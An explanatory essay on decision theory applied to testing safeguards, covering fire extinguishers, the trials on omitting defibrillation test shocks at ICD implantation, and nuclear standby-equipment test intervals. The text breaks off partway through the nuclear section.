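# When leaving a safeguard untested beats testing it

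## How to tell whether a test is worth its risk

A safeguard is a device, procedure or barrier that stands idle until an emergency and must then work, such as a fire extinguisher, a lifeboat or a nuclear reactor's backup diesel generator. Its defects can stay hidden while it is idle, so the owner of a dead extinguisher may find out only during a fire. The usual remedy is to test the safeguard by making it do all or part of its job when nothing is at stake. Testing works so often that people tend to overlook its risks. But a test can also wear a safeguard out, leave it switched off, injure the testers or, rarely, cause the disaster the safeguard was meant to prevent. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to judge whether the knowledge gained is worth that risk, and the core of the answer is one line of algebra.

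An owner who wonders whether her fire extinguisher works might squeeze the handle for a second. If nothing comes out, she has found a defect. But powder may come out even though the pressure would never last through a real fire, so she misses the defect. Or the puff may look feeble to her, and she throws away a sound extinguisher. Whatever she sees, the squeeze itself may do harm. Amerex, a manufacturer, tells buyers of its factory-charged models not to test them at all, since even a small discharge can make the extinguisher lose its pressure and leave it "less effective or useless in case of a fire".

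### What free information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative for a single person who maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are), provided that getting the information doesn't itself make any outcome worse.

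The proof is short. For each act $a$ and each possible result $e$, let $g(a,e)$ be the probability of $e$ multiplied by the expected utility of $a$ once $e$ is known. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all results, and so can get at best the largest total that any single act yields. Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each result:

$$\sum_e \max_a g(a,e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e g(a,e)$$

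At every result the tailored choice does at least as well as the one-size choice, so the sum does too. The two sums are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this with taxation: a government that can give each American state the tax regime that suits it best cannot have a lower national income than one that must impose a single regime on all fifty.

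Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's theorem in a two-page note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The core of Savage's argument, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that "the person is free to ignore the observation." David Blackwell had proved a more general result in 1951, that one experiment is at least as valuable as another to every expected-utility maximiser, in every decision, exactly when the other is a garbled copy of it, meaning the same result with noise added. Not looking at all amounts to the most garbled copy of any experiment, so Good's theorem follows as the extreme case.

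### Why a test is not free information

The theorem applies only if performing the experiment does not affect the state of the world in any relevant way, a condition that is easy to miss. Skyrms states it in *The Value of Knowledge* and takes his counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it early to make sure it is dry, so he can't use it when he needs it.

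Lighting a match to test it uses it up, and squeezing a fire extinguisher to test it does the same to a lesser degree. Savage's shortcut fails here because the owner can ignore the puff of powder but not the lost pressure. An extinguisher hung back on the wall after the squeeze has different prospects from one that was never tested. Reading a pressure gauge is close to free information in Good's sense, but a test that exercises the device is not, so the calculation has to count the harm it does as well as the knowledge it provides.

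The calculation uses eight quantities. A demand is an occasion when someone needs the safeguard. Harm can be in any unit, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | chance, before testing, that the safeguard has a defect and would fail when needed | 0.02 |
| $d$ | chance that the test reveals a defect that is there | 0.9 |
| $s$ | chance of a demand before the next check | 0.05 |
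| $r$ | chance that someone repairs a revealed defect before the next demand | 1 |
| $L$ | loss if a demand comes and the safeguard fails | 1000 |
| $H$ | expected harm done by carrying out one test, whatever its result | 0.5 |
| $f$ | chance that the test condemns a sound safeguard (a false alarm) | 0.05 |
| $C$ | cost of a false alarm | 10 |

Now compare two owners of identical safeguards. One leaves hers alone. It has a defect with chance $q$, a demand comes with chance $s$, and the two together cost $L$, so her expected loss is $qsL$. The other owner tests. He finds and repairs a defect in time with chance $dr$, which brings the expected loss from defects down to $q(1-dr)sL$. He also bears the harm $H$, and with chance $(1-q)f$ he condemns a sound safeguard at a cost of $C$. Testing is the better course when what he saves exceeds what he adds:

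$$q\,d\,s\,r\,L \;>\; H + (1-q)\,f\,C$$

This calculation makes a few simplifications. Multiplying $q$ by $s$ assumes that defects and demands arrive independently, which fails if one hard frost both bursts the pipes and jams the valve. The calculation also omits the price of a genuine repair, which should be subtracted from the left-hand side where it matters. Finally, $H$ is an average, so $H = 0.5$ in the example could mean a small loss at every test or a one-in-a-thousand accident half as bad as the disaster. A run of tests without an accident is consistent with either, which makes $H$ hard to estimate when rare, very large losses make up most of the average.

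With the numbers in the table and no false alarms, the left-hand side is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 × 1000 = 0.9. The test itself causes 0.5 in harm, so its net benefit is 0.4. False alarms add 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 in harm, which turns the benefit into a net harm of 0.09. The test does more harm than good here even though it correctly passes 95% of sound safeguards, because nearly all the safeguards tested are sound.

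Solving the rule for $q$ gives the break-even chance of a defect:

$$q^* = \frac{H + fC}{d\,s\,r\,L + fC}$$

In the example, $q^*$ is 1/45.5, or about 0.022, and without false alarms it would be about 0.011. The assumed defect chance of 0.02 is just below 0.022. Few owners know $q$ that precisely, and the 0.09 lost by testing is small compared with the expected loss of 1 without the test. It is therefore fair to conclude only that skipping the test is no worse than doing it, not that skipping is better. If $q$ were 0.04, the test would gain 0.82.

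One kind of harm simplifies the rule a good deal. Suppose that all a test can do wrong is disable a sound safeguard without anyone noticing, as the squeeze may do to the extinguisher, and call the chance of this $h$. The harm is then $H = (1-q)hsL$, and if there are no false alarms the rule shrinks to

$$q\,d\,r \;>\; (1-q)\,h$$

The chance of a demand and the size of the loss have both cancelled out, so the choice depends only on whether the test removes more defects than it creates. The common argument that a safeguard is too important to go untested has no force against harm of this sort, since the safeguard's importance multiplies the damage from a botched test exactly as much as the benefit of a good one. With $q = 0.02$, $d = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the test does more harm than good once it ruins more than about one sound device in 54.

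The advice for water heaters is the opposite of the advice for extinguishers, and the rule helps explain why. The valve near the top of the tank prevents an explosion by opening if temperature or pressure climbs too high, and the National Board's *Residential Water Heater Safety* tells owners to test it once a year. Lifting the lever to test it also carries risks. The Washington State Department of Health (2025) warns that the valve may need replacing if it keeps leaking afterwards, and calls for a drain line to prevent scalds and water damage. But a dripping valve is easy to see, so an owner who has damaged it is likely to notice and replace it. Lost pressure in an extinguisher is easier to overlook. Extinguisher owners also have a better way to learn about its condition. Under the Minnesota Department of Health's rules, regular maintenance includes a trained technician's examination of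 the mechanical parts, the contents and the means of expelling them, and many stored-pressure types are emptied and examined internally every six years. These examinations provide substitute evidence, which is information about a safeguard that can be obtained without exercising it in full.

### Thresholds from medicine

A biopsy or a catheter can injure the patient it is meant to diagnose, so doctors had to face this problem early. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) included the test's risk in the decision and derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two, basing treatment on the result.

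Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write out both thresholds in modern notation. The lower one is the same expression as $q^*$, with disease in place of the defect and treatment in place of repair. The benefit of treating a sick patient corresponds to $srL$, and the harm of treating a healthy one corresponds to $C$. They also point to a related formula from 1884, in which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts. In the present symbols, that profit is $q\,d$ times the gain from a correct warning minus $(1-q)f$ times the loss from a false one. The formula has no $H$ term because a forecast does not affect the tornado.

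The upper threshold matters for safeguards as well, because an owner can often replace a device without testing it. In the example, an owner with no test at hand should start replacing once the chance of a defect passes $C/(C + srL)$, which is 10/60, or one in six. With the test available, she should replace without testing only above

$$\frac{(1-f)C - H}{(1-f)C + (1-d)\,s\,r\,L}$$

or about 0.62. So the test is worth doing for any defect chance between 2.2 and 62 per cent. It is worth most at one in six, where the owner is most torn between leaving the device and replacing it, and there it gains about 6.6. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, prove the general pattern for a perfect test: its value rises with the probability of disease up to the point where the patient would choose treatment anyway, and falls after that. As $H$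 grows, the two thresholds close in on each other. In the example they meet when $H$ reaches about 7.1, and beyond that no chance of a defect, high or low, justifies the test.

A result that would change no action is worth nothing, and this holds however accurate the test is. The textbook chapter *Deciding when to test* (2014) opens with a poster from an emergency department that asks doctors what they will do if the test is positive and what they will do if it is negative. "If the answers are the same, then don't do the test." For safeguards the usual culprit is $r$. If the extinguisher hangs in a remote cabin and no replacement will arrive this season, then $r = 0$, the left-hand side of the rule is zero, and any harm at all makes the test a bad idea. (One could object that the owner sleeps better for knowing. Bleichrodt and colleagues do count the relief from uncertainty as a separate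 benefit, one that grows with the patient's dislike of risk. It seems a thin reason to let the pressure out of an extinguisher.)

Böttcher and Felder mainly study how to combine tests, but their result about order is useful when one test is harmful and the other harmless. If a safeguard counts as defective only when it fails both tests, the order doesn't affect the information gained. It does affect the harm, because the tester runs the second test only if the safeguard fails the first. So the harmless test should usually go first.

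Adding a preliminary check to the example shows how much this can matter. The check is free and harmless, but it catches only 80 per cent of defects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound devices. Acting on that check alone loses 0.18 because it raises so many false alarms, and acting on the full test alone loses 0.09. But if the owner runs the full test only on devices that the check has flagged, she runs it 11.4 per cent of the time, its expected harm falls from 0.5 to 0.057, and almost no false alarms remain. She catches 72 per cent of defects instead of 90, but using both tests still gains 0.61. The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption for medical tests and note that in practice results may be correlated, which could shrink the advantage.

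### When even free information can hurt

The objections so far are consistent with Good's theorem, because they rely only on the fact that testing uses resources or can damage the safeguard. But information can also leave a person worse off when getting it takes no resources and does no damage to the safeguard.

Games are the best-known source of cases in which information hurts the person who has it. Wheeler describes an example by the economist Martin Osborne with two players and two equally likely states of the world, where neither player can tell which state they are in. Without that information, the second player has one move that is best whatever the first player does. The first player can count on that move and cooperates, and each gets 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first player knows she has learned it, the second player prefers a different move in each state.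 The first player foresees this and chooses a safe option, which reduces the second player's payoff to 1.5 at most. The information hurts the second player only because the first player reacts to her having it, and she would do better to refuse it even if it were free.

Osborne assumed that free information can't hurt a person deciding alone, and Wheeler disputes this. The assumption depends on expected utility with exact probabilities, and some decision theorists think that a person who knows very little should hold a range of probabilities instead. Imagine a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, both tossed out of sight. A ticket that pays one dollar if the fair coin landed heads is a good buy at 40 cents. Then someone offers to reveal whether the two coins match. If they do, the chance that the fair coin shows heads equals the chance that the second coin does, which could be anything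 from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the range is just as wide. A cautious chooser who goes by the worst probability in her range will refuse the ticket after either answer. She knows this beforehand, so she can see that the free answer would make her refuse a bet she now considers good. This widening is called dilation, and Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that with sets of probabilities it can be better to ignore even relevant information. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) when a rational person would pay not to receive free data, and they too looked for the answer in departures from the standard theory.

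Good's theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for rather than by what it causes. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars under an opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a second box with a thousand dollars in plain view. An evidential decision theorist would decline a free peek under the opaque box because, whatever he saw, he would then take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing.

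The exceptions closest to everyday testing involve people who will handle the result badly. Good's proof assumes that the person knows she will revise her beliefs correctly, and Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. Ahmed and Salow give a cleaner but contested case. An unmarked dial can point to any of 60 positions, and an onlooker can read it only to within one position on either side. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, with each bet costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if she wins. Before she looks, she rightly refuses both bets. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so she bets on even and loses. If it is at 52, she bets on odd and also loses. The glance misleads her wherever the hand is, and she could have worked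 that out in advance. The case depends on her being unable to tell exactly which evidence the glance gave her, and philosophers disagree about whether perception works like that. In practice, an otherwise harmless check can do damage if the operator reliably misreads the gauge.

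## Implanted defibrillators: leaving out the test shock

Most owners can only guess at the numbers in the rule, because nobody randomly assigns safeguards such as fire extinguishers to tested and untested groups. Cardiologists have run that experiment on the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a battery-powered device for people at high risk of sudden cardiac death. Its main purpose is to detect ventricular fibrillation and end it with an electric shock. During fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, so blood stops circulating and the person dies within minutes unless something restores a working rhythm. In the usual design, the transvenous ICD, a doctor places the device under the skin below the left collarbone and threads a wire, called a lead, through a vein into the heart.

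To test a new ICD, doctors used to stop the heart's normal rhythm on purpose. With the patient sedated or under anaesthesia, they triggered fibrillation and waited for the device to detect and end it. *ICD Shock, Not Ventricular Fibrillation, Causes Elevation of High Sensitive Troponin T* describes the typical routine. The team induced fibrillation twice, each time with a small shock delivered as the heart muscle was recovering from a beat. The device passed if it ended the fibrillation at 10 joules below its maximum output, which left some energy in reserve. If it failed, they could move the lead or change the hardware and test again.

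John Day, then president-elect of the Heart Rhythm Society, told Cardiac Rhythm News in *Defibrillation testing* that American doctors had given test shocks since the first ICD won approval in 1985. Van der Stuijt, Quast and Knops (2020) recount in *Defibrillation testing during implantation of the subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* that early implanters lowered the energy step by step to find the weakest shock that worked, and repeated this periodically. As devices improved, most doctors cut the testing down to a single successful shock, and some began to ask whether even that was necessary.

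### What the test can do to a patient

The best-known count of the harm from testing comes from a Canadian survey by Birnie, Tung and colleagues (2008), *Complications associated with defibrillation threshold testing*. Pires (2010) reports their figures in *Defibrillation Testing of the Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator*. Among 19,067 implantations, testing led to three deaths (0.016 per cent), five strokes (0.026 per cent) and 27 prolonged resuscitations (0.14 per cent), two of which had serious after-effects. Together, these 35 events amount to about one for every 545 implantations.

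Some of this harm looks avoidable. Two of the three deaths followed a second round of fibrillation, even though the devices had already passed the first with at least 10 joules to spare. All five strokes happened to people with persistent atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers that lets blood clots form there. In four of the five, the shock also restored a normal rhythm in those chambers, which can send a clot towards the brain. Pires postpones testing in such patients until they have had at least three weeks of stable treatment with blood thinners.

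The true rates are probably higher than the Canadian percentages, because the 19,067 implantations include patients who never had the test. Pires adds that doctors often don't test the sickest patients, who would be most likely to be harmed. Death rates vary widely in smaller series. *Significance of intraoperative testing in right-sided implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* cites rates of 0.2 per cent and 0.4 per cent from two other groups and reports no deaths among its own 1,668 patients. At the Canadian rate, only a quarter of a death would be expected in a group that size, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence that the test is safe.

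Comparing tested with untested patients in ordinary practice doesn't settle the matter either. Healey, Birnie and colleagues (2010), in *Defibrillation Testing at the Time of ICD Insertion*, followed 2,173 patients in Ontario and found complications around the operation in 8.7 per cent of those tested and 8.3 per cent of the rest. But the doctors had tended to test patients for whom the test was less risky. That selection could also make testing look beneficial when it isn't. At Pires's hospital the untested patients had worse overall survival, and he could not tell whether they had simply been sicker to begin with.

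### The randomised trials

Random assignment removes that problem. The largest trial was SIMPLE, which Healey, Hohnloser and colleagues (2015) reported in *Cardioverter defibrillator implantation without induction of ventricular fibrillation*. Between January 2009 and April 2011, they enrolled 2,500 patients receiving a first ICD at 85 hospitals in 18 countries. A computer assigned 1,253 to have the test and 1,247 to go without, and the patients didn't know which group they were in. To pass, a device had to end fibrillation once at 17 joules or twice at 21. Doctors set the first shock to 31 joules in both groups.

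The researchers counted patients who died of an arrhythmia (a disturbance of the heart's rhythm) or had a failed appropriate shock, meaning one that did not end a spontaneous episode of ventricular fibrillation or of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Over an average of 3.1 years, this happened to 90 untested patients (7.2 per cent) and 104 tested ones (8.3 per cent). The abstract labels the rounded percentages "per year", but the counts show that they cover the whole follow-up. The hazard ratio was 0.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.14), meaning that untested patients had these events at 86 per cent of the rate of tested patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Shockless IMPLant Evaluation* reports arrhythmic deaths in 5.2 per cent of untested patients and 5.8 per cent of tested ones, and failed shocks in 2.2 and 3.0 per cent, differences that chance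 could easily explain.

Healey, Hohnloser and colleagues also compared two sets of complications in the first 30 days. A broad set affected 69 of 1,236 untested patients (5.6 per cent) and 81 of 1,242 tested ones (6.5 per cent; p = 0.33). A narrower set, limited in advance to the events most likely to result directly from testing, affected 3.2 per cent of untested patients and 4.5 per cent of tested ones (p = 0.08). Neither difference was statistically significant. Among individual complications, 0.1 per cent of untested patients and 0.6 per cent of tested ones needed an unplanned breathing tube (p = 0.03), but because the trial examined many outcomes, a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence.

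*Intra-operative defibrillation testing and clinical shock efficacy in patients with implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Bänsch, Bonnemeier and colleagues, 2015) reports the NORDIC ICD trial of 1,077 patients. The trial measured how often the first shock ended a real episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, and did not combine this with deaths. Over a median of 22.8 months, first shocks worked 3.0 percentage points more often in the untested group, with an interval from 3.0 points worse to 9.0 points better. Within 30 days, 17.6 per cent of tested and 13.9 per cent of untested patients had serious adverse events related to the procedure (p = 0.095). Doctors set every device to 40 joules whatever the test had shown, so a poor result could lead them to move a lead or change the hardware, but not to raise the shock energy.

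### What "non-inferior" means

Both trials were non-inferiority trials, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new approach could be and still be acceptable. They declare success only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. A conventional trial, by contrast, may find no difference simply because it enrolled too few patients. SIMPLE's margin was a hazard ratio of 1.5, and the upper end of its interval was 1.14. NORDIC ICD's margin was a 10-point drop in first-shock success, and the worst value in its interval was a 3-point drop.

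These margins were generous. With 8.3 per cent of tested patients having a bad outcome, a hazard ratio of 1.5 would have meant about four more bad outcomes per hundred patients. The observed upper limit was much lower, at 1.14, but it still allows for about one more per hundred. "No worse" here means "not much worse, and quite possibly better". Neither trial proves that omitting the test prevents failed shocks or arrhythmic deaths.

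The case for omitting the test therefore depends on the harm and expense of testing. If patients are about equally well protected either way, it is better not to stop the heart for a test. Healey drew that conclusion when he told Cardiac Rhythm News that doctors should prefer not to test in routine implantations. The money saved is less certain than the harm avoided. Healey, Dorian and colleagues (2010) reported on 361 patients in *Canadian Registry of ICD Implant Testing Procedures (CREDIT)*, and found that an implantation cost $844 more with testing, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was clearer among patients who were only having an old device replaced, at $28,017 with testing and $24,545 without.

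Boston Scientific, which made the devices used in SIMPLE, helped fund the trial. A manufacturer has a reason to want simpler operations because more doctors could then perform them, and Pires had warned in 2010 against dropping the test for that reason. Random assignment makes it hard for such an interest to distort a count of deaths, and the results of NORDIC ICD support those of SIMPLE.

### Why one shock reveals so little

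Testing brings no measurable benefit partly because modern ICDs rarely fail the test. In the CREDIT registry, 97 per cent of tested patients met the 10-joule margin, and doctors had to modify the system in 2.3 per cent. *Effect of defibrillation testing on management* reports a higher rate, with 16 of 168 implantations (nearly one in ten) needing changes after the test.

The test result is also noisy. Van der Stuijt and colleagues explain that each patient's probability of a successful shock rises with energy, without a sharp threshold, so a shock that fails once may succeed the next time at the same setting. Suppose, using assumed numbers, that a well-placed device ends fibrillation 95 per cent of the time at the test energy, a badly placed one does so 60 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of devices are badly placed. A pass lowers the chance of bad placement only from 3 per cent to 1.9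 per cent. A failure raises it to 20 per cent, so four out of five devices that fail are well placed. More shocks would give a clearer answer, but each requires another round of fibrillation, and two of the three Canadian deaths occurred after a second round.

Even a perfect reading of the curve would not account for many of these patients' deaths. *Intraoperative Application of the PRAETORIAN Score* points out that induced fibrillation is artificial and brief, and that ending it does not guarantee that the device will end a spontaneous arrhythmia. The SIMPLE figures suggest a further limit. In the tested group, 5.8 per cent died of an arrhythmia and 3.0 per cent had a failed shock, but only 8.3 per cent had at least one of these outcomes. Only about half a percentage point had both, so most of those who died of an arrhythmia had no failed shock on record. Pires had already argued that sudden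 deaths among ICD patients seldom result from a device's failure to defibrillate, and attributed them to acute medical events that no test at implantation could anticipate.

Acting on a bad result carries its own risk. Moving a lead prolongs the operation, and doctors must induce fibrillation again to find out whether the move helped. Reopening the chest on a later day is worse. *Complications of ICD Replacements* lists infection as the most common major complication of replacing an old device, affecting 23 patients (1.7 per cent).

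### The rule with real numbers

The decision rule combines these figures, measuring harm in deaths. Some quantities have no published figure, so the table marks where we made assumptions, most of which favour the test.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $qd$, chance that the test finds a defect | 0.023 | Share of tested systems that doctors modified, from Healey, Dorian and colleagues |
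| $s$, chance that the patient needs a shock within three years | 0.15 | Assumed |
| $r$, chance of repair in time | 1 | Assumed |
| $L$, loss if the device fails | 1 death | Assumed |
| $H$, harm of one test | 0.0005 deaths | Counts from Birnie and colleagues, with assumed weights |
| $C$, cost of a false alarm | 0 | Assumed |

The value for $H$ is based on a weighted total of 6.5 deaths, with the three Canadian deaths counted in full and the five strokes and two damaging resuscitations counted as half a death each. It assumes that two-thirds of the 19,067 patients had the test, roughly the share that Healey, Birnie and colleagues later found among new implantations in Ontario.

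On these numbers, testing prevents 0.023 × 0.15 = 0.00345 deaths per patient, or about 35 in 10,000, and causes about 5. This assumes that every device doctors modified would otherwise have failed to save its patient. But a device that misses a 10-joule margin may still work at full power, and an ICD whose first shock fails can deliver another. Testing prevents more deaths than it causes only if more than about one in seven of the modified devices would have failed.

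Nobody has measured that share directly for transvenous devices. The closest evidence comes from a newer type whose lead runs behind the breastbone, outside the heart. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 80 patients had no immediate success with a 10-joule margin. Shocks at higher energy worked in 75 of them, leaving five failures, or one in 16. If the same share held for transvenous devices, the test would prevent about 2 deaths in 10,000 and cause about 5. This estimate is weak because it relies on a different device, but it shows how easily the balance between deaths prevented and deaths caused can reverse.

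The estimate of $H$ is just as open to dispute. In SIMPLE, the complications most likely to result from testing were 1.3 percentage points more common in the tested group. If each counted as a twentieth of a death, $H$ would be 0.00065 and the break-even share would rise from one in seven to about one in five.

SIMPLE was too small to show whether the test prevents 35 deaths in 10,000. That would be a benefit of about a third of one per cent, and the trial's confidence interval allows for a benefit of about one per cent. In the trials, omitting the test was no worse for routine transvenous implantations. Whether it was better depends on how many of the devices that fail the test would have failed when the patient needed them.

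### Devices placed under the skin

Some patients receive a subcutaneous ICD, whose generator and lead lie under the skin, outside the rib cage, with nothing in the heart or its veins. The shock has to cross more tissue, so the device delivers 80 joules. Doctors went on testing these devices after SIMPLE, and van der Stuijt and colleagues explain why its results don't automatically apply to them. In SIMPLE, doctors assigned patients to a group only after electrical measurements through the lead had shown that it was well placed, so even patients who skipped the test shock had this check. These measurements are less informative for a subcutaneous device, which doctors position by landmarks on the body, with widely varying results.

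Van der Stuijt and colleagues cite a study in which American doctors tested only 75 per cent of new subcutaneous devices, less often than the guidelines advised. They also tabulate reasons to doubt that doctors can learn much from a pass. In one early study, the device passed all 304 tests, but its first shock ended only 35 of 38 spontaneous episodes. In a French registry of about 4,900 patients, which NEJM Clinician summarises, doctors tested 83 per cent of the patients, and the device failed 1 per cent of the tests. Complications affected 0.1 per cent, including two patients who died. If we count only those deaths and keep the table's other assumptions, the test would prevent as many deaths as it caused, provided that a third of the devices that failed it would truly have let the patient die. Two deaths are too few to establish a rate, but the comparison is less favourable to testing than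 the one for transvenous devices.

Doctors lacked a way to detect a badly placed device without a test shock. Computer modeling identified three things that raise the energy needed to defibrillate the heart: fat beneath the lead's shock coil, fat beneath the generator, and a generator placed too far forward on the chest. All three are visible on an ordinary chest X-ray. Researchers in Amsterdam used them to create the PRAETORIAN score, a form of substitute evidence. A total below 90 means a low risk that the shock will fail.

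*Subcutaneous Defibrillator Implantation With or Without Defibrillation Test* (Knops, Marquie and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of this approach, PRAETORIAN-DFT. Researchers at 37 centres randomly assigned 482 patients to have the test shock and 483 to have the X-ray score instead, and followed them for a median of 41 months. The first shock against a spontaneous arrhythmia failed in 1.7 per cent of the X-ray group and 2.3 per cent of the tested group. The failure rate in the X-ray group was therefore 0.6 percentage points lower, with an interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher, which was within the margin of 3 points.

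That margin was wide for such a rare event, since it would have allowed more than twice as many failures as the tested group had. The actual upper limit of 1.4 points still allows for about 60 per cent more failures. The deaths showed no sign of hidden harm from skipping the test, although there were too few arrhythmic deaths to compare. *PRAETORIAN DFT Trial*, a summary sheet from Boston Scientific, which makes the device and funded the study, lists one arrhythmic death in the X-ray group and three in the tested group.

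The evidence of harm from testing is firmer here than in SIMPLE. Complications that the test may have caused affected 1.7 per cent of the tested group and none of the X-ray group. The overall complication rate within 30 days was 4.8 per cent with testing and 1.7 per cent without (p < 0.01). Two patients in each group needed a later operation because the device was badly positioned, so leaving out the test did not lead to more repairs. For these subcutaneous devices, it was also no worse on failed shocks.

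Patients in the X-ray group who scored 90 or more were still supposed to have the test shock. The earlier arithmetic favoured this arrangement, in which everyone gets a harmless check and only those it flags get the harmful test. But 459 of the 483 patients scored below 90, so the trial can't show how much the score contributed. Patients might have done about as well with no check at all, but no randomised trial has tested that with subcutaneous devices.

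The score is a rough guide to which devices will pass the test shock. According to Boston Scientific, devices with a score below 90 passed 99 per cent of the time. *The risk of failure of subcutaneous implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy* puts the figure at 97 per cent and reports that only 11 per cent of devices with higher scores failed. A high score is therefore a better reason to test the device than to operate again. The study also reports that up to 27 per cent of X-rays in the trial were unsuitable for scoring. It adds that doctors usually calculate the score after surgery, when correcting a bad position means reopening the wound and risking infection. Several groups are now trying to score the position during the operation, using live X-ray images.

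### Who should still have the test

The main international guidance is a 2015 consensus statement on how to program and test ICDs, issued by the Heart Rhythm Society and partner societies. The Heart Rhythm Society reaffirmed it in 2020 and planned to reassess it by October 2025. Under the statement, it is reasonable to omit the test for a first transvenous ICD on the left side if the electrical measurements are good and the lead is in the right place on X-ray, but the test is recommended for every subcutaneous device. That recommendation predates PRAETORIAN-DFT, and Knops and colleagues still described testing as recommended when they published their results. Boston Scientific says it is reviewing its own advice to test in light of the trial.

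Under the statement, testing is also reasonable when the device goes on the right side of the chest or when doctors replace an old generator. SIMPLE excluded patients who were expected to need a right-sided device, so its reassuring result doesn't cover them. Van der Stuijt and colleagues would also test people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and those with arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease of the right side of the heart. Among patients with subcutaneous devices, they would still test anyone whose device has already failed to stop a real arrhythmia, anyone whose heart signal has weakened since implantation, and people with an unusually shaped chest.

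These patients are more likely to have a defect. *Effect of defibrillation testing on management* finds that the heart drug amiodarone multiplied the odds of failing the test by 4.6, although the interval is wide, from 1.2 to 17, because the study covered only 168 implantations. Applying that factor to the CREDIT figure raises the share of tests that find a problem from 2.3 per cent to about 10 per cent. Under the rule, the test would then break even if only one in 29 of the devices it flagged would truly have failed, compared with one in seven for the average patient.

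Other patients should not have the test because it is too dangerous for them. The consensus statement lists people with a recent clot in the heart, atrial fibrillation without adequate blood thinners, a critically narrowed aortic valve, unstable coronary disease, a recent stroke or unstable blood pressure. Some people belong on both lists. For example, a patient who takes amiodarone and has a clot in the heart has more reason than most to doubt the device, but is also at greater risk from the test. If the device is subcutaneous, the X-ray score offers some information without the shock.

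## Reactor valves and diesel generators: testing too often

Doctors mainly have to decide whether to test a new ICD at all, since the patient faces the test shock only once or twice, but nuclear engineers must test emergency equipment repeatedly for decades and mainly have to decide how often. Much of this equipment is on standby. Diesel generators are there in case the electricity grid fails, and isolation valves stay open for months but must shut in an accident. If a part of an idle diesel corrodes through, the control room shows no sign of it, so the longer the gap between tests, the more likely a hidden failure has already happened.

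### The best interval

Suppose that an idle device breaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. Just after a successful test, the chance that it is broken is zero. After $t$ hours the chance is about $\lambda t$, so it climbs to $\lambda T$ by the end of a test interval of $T$ hours and averages half of that. Testing also takes time. If each test puts the device out of service for $\tau$ hours, it is missing for a fraction $\tau/T$ of the time. The unavailability, meaning the fraction of time for which the device would not work if called on, is roughly the sum of the two:

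$$U(T) = \frac{\lambda T}{2} + \frac{\tau}{T}$$

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest where the two slopes cancel, at $\lambda/2 = \tau/T^2$, which gives the best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.00001 per hour (one failure in about 11 years) and $\tau$ = 2 hours, the best interval is about 632 hours, or 26 days. The device is then unavailable 0.63 per cent of the time, half of it because of hidden failures and half because of the tests themselves. Misestimating $\lambda$ by a factor of four would halve or double the interval, which raises the unavailability only to 0.79 per cent. Weekly tests would raise it to 1.3 per cent and quarterly tests to 1.2 per cent, about twice the minimum.

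The formula leaves out failures that occur on starting regardless of how long the device has been idle. These add a constant to $U$ that no choice of interval can reduce. The formula also assumes that a device under test can't respond to a real emergency, but good design can remove that problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Periodic Testing of Diesel Generator Units Used as Onsite Electric Power Systems* (1977), calls for an override where necessary, so that a diesel under test can still respond to an emergency. With a perfect override, $\tau$ falls to zero and so does the optimal interval, which would mean testing without pause. The formula gives this absurd result because it counts downtime as the only harm a test can do.

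### What a test detects and what it causes

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), a group led from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, set out to count the other harms. They measured everything in core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would badly damage a reactor's fuel. They took this figure from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways an accident could begin and estimates how likely the safety systems and the operators are to fail afterwards.

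The first half of their method is the test-detected risk, which comes from failures that arise between tests and stay hidden until the next one. If the core damage frequency is $R_1$ with the device broken and $R_0$ with it working, the test-detected risk is

$$R_D = \frac{\lambda T}{2}\,(R_1 - R_0)$$

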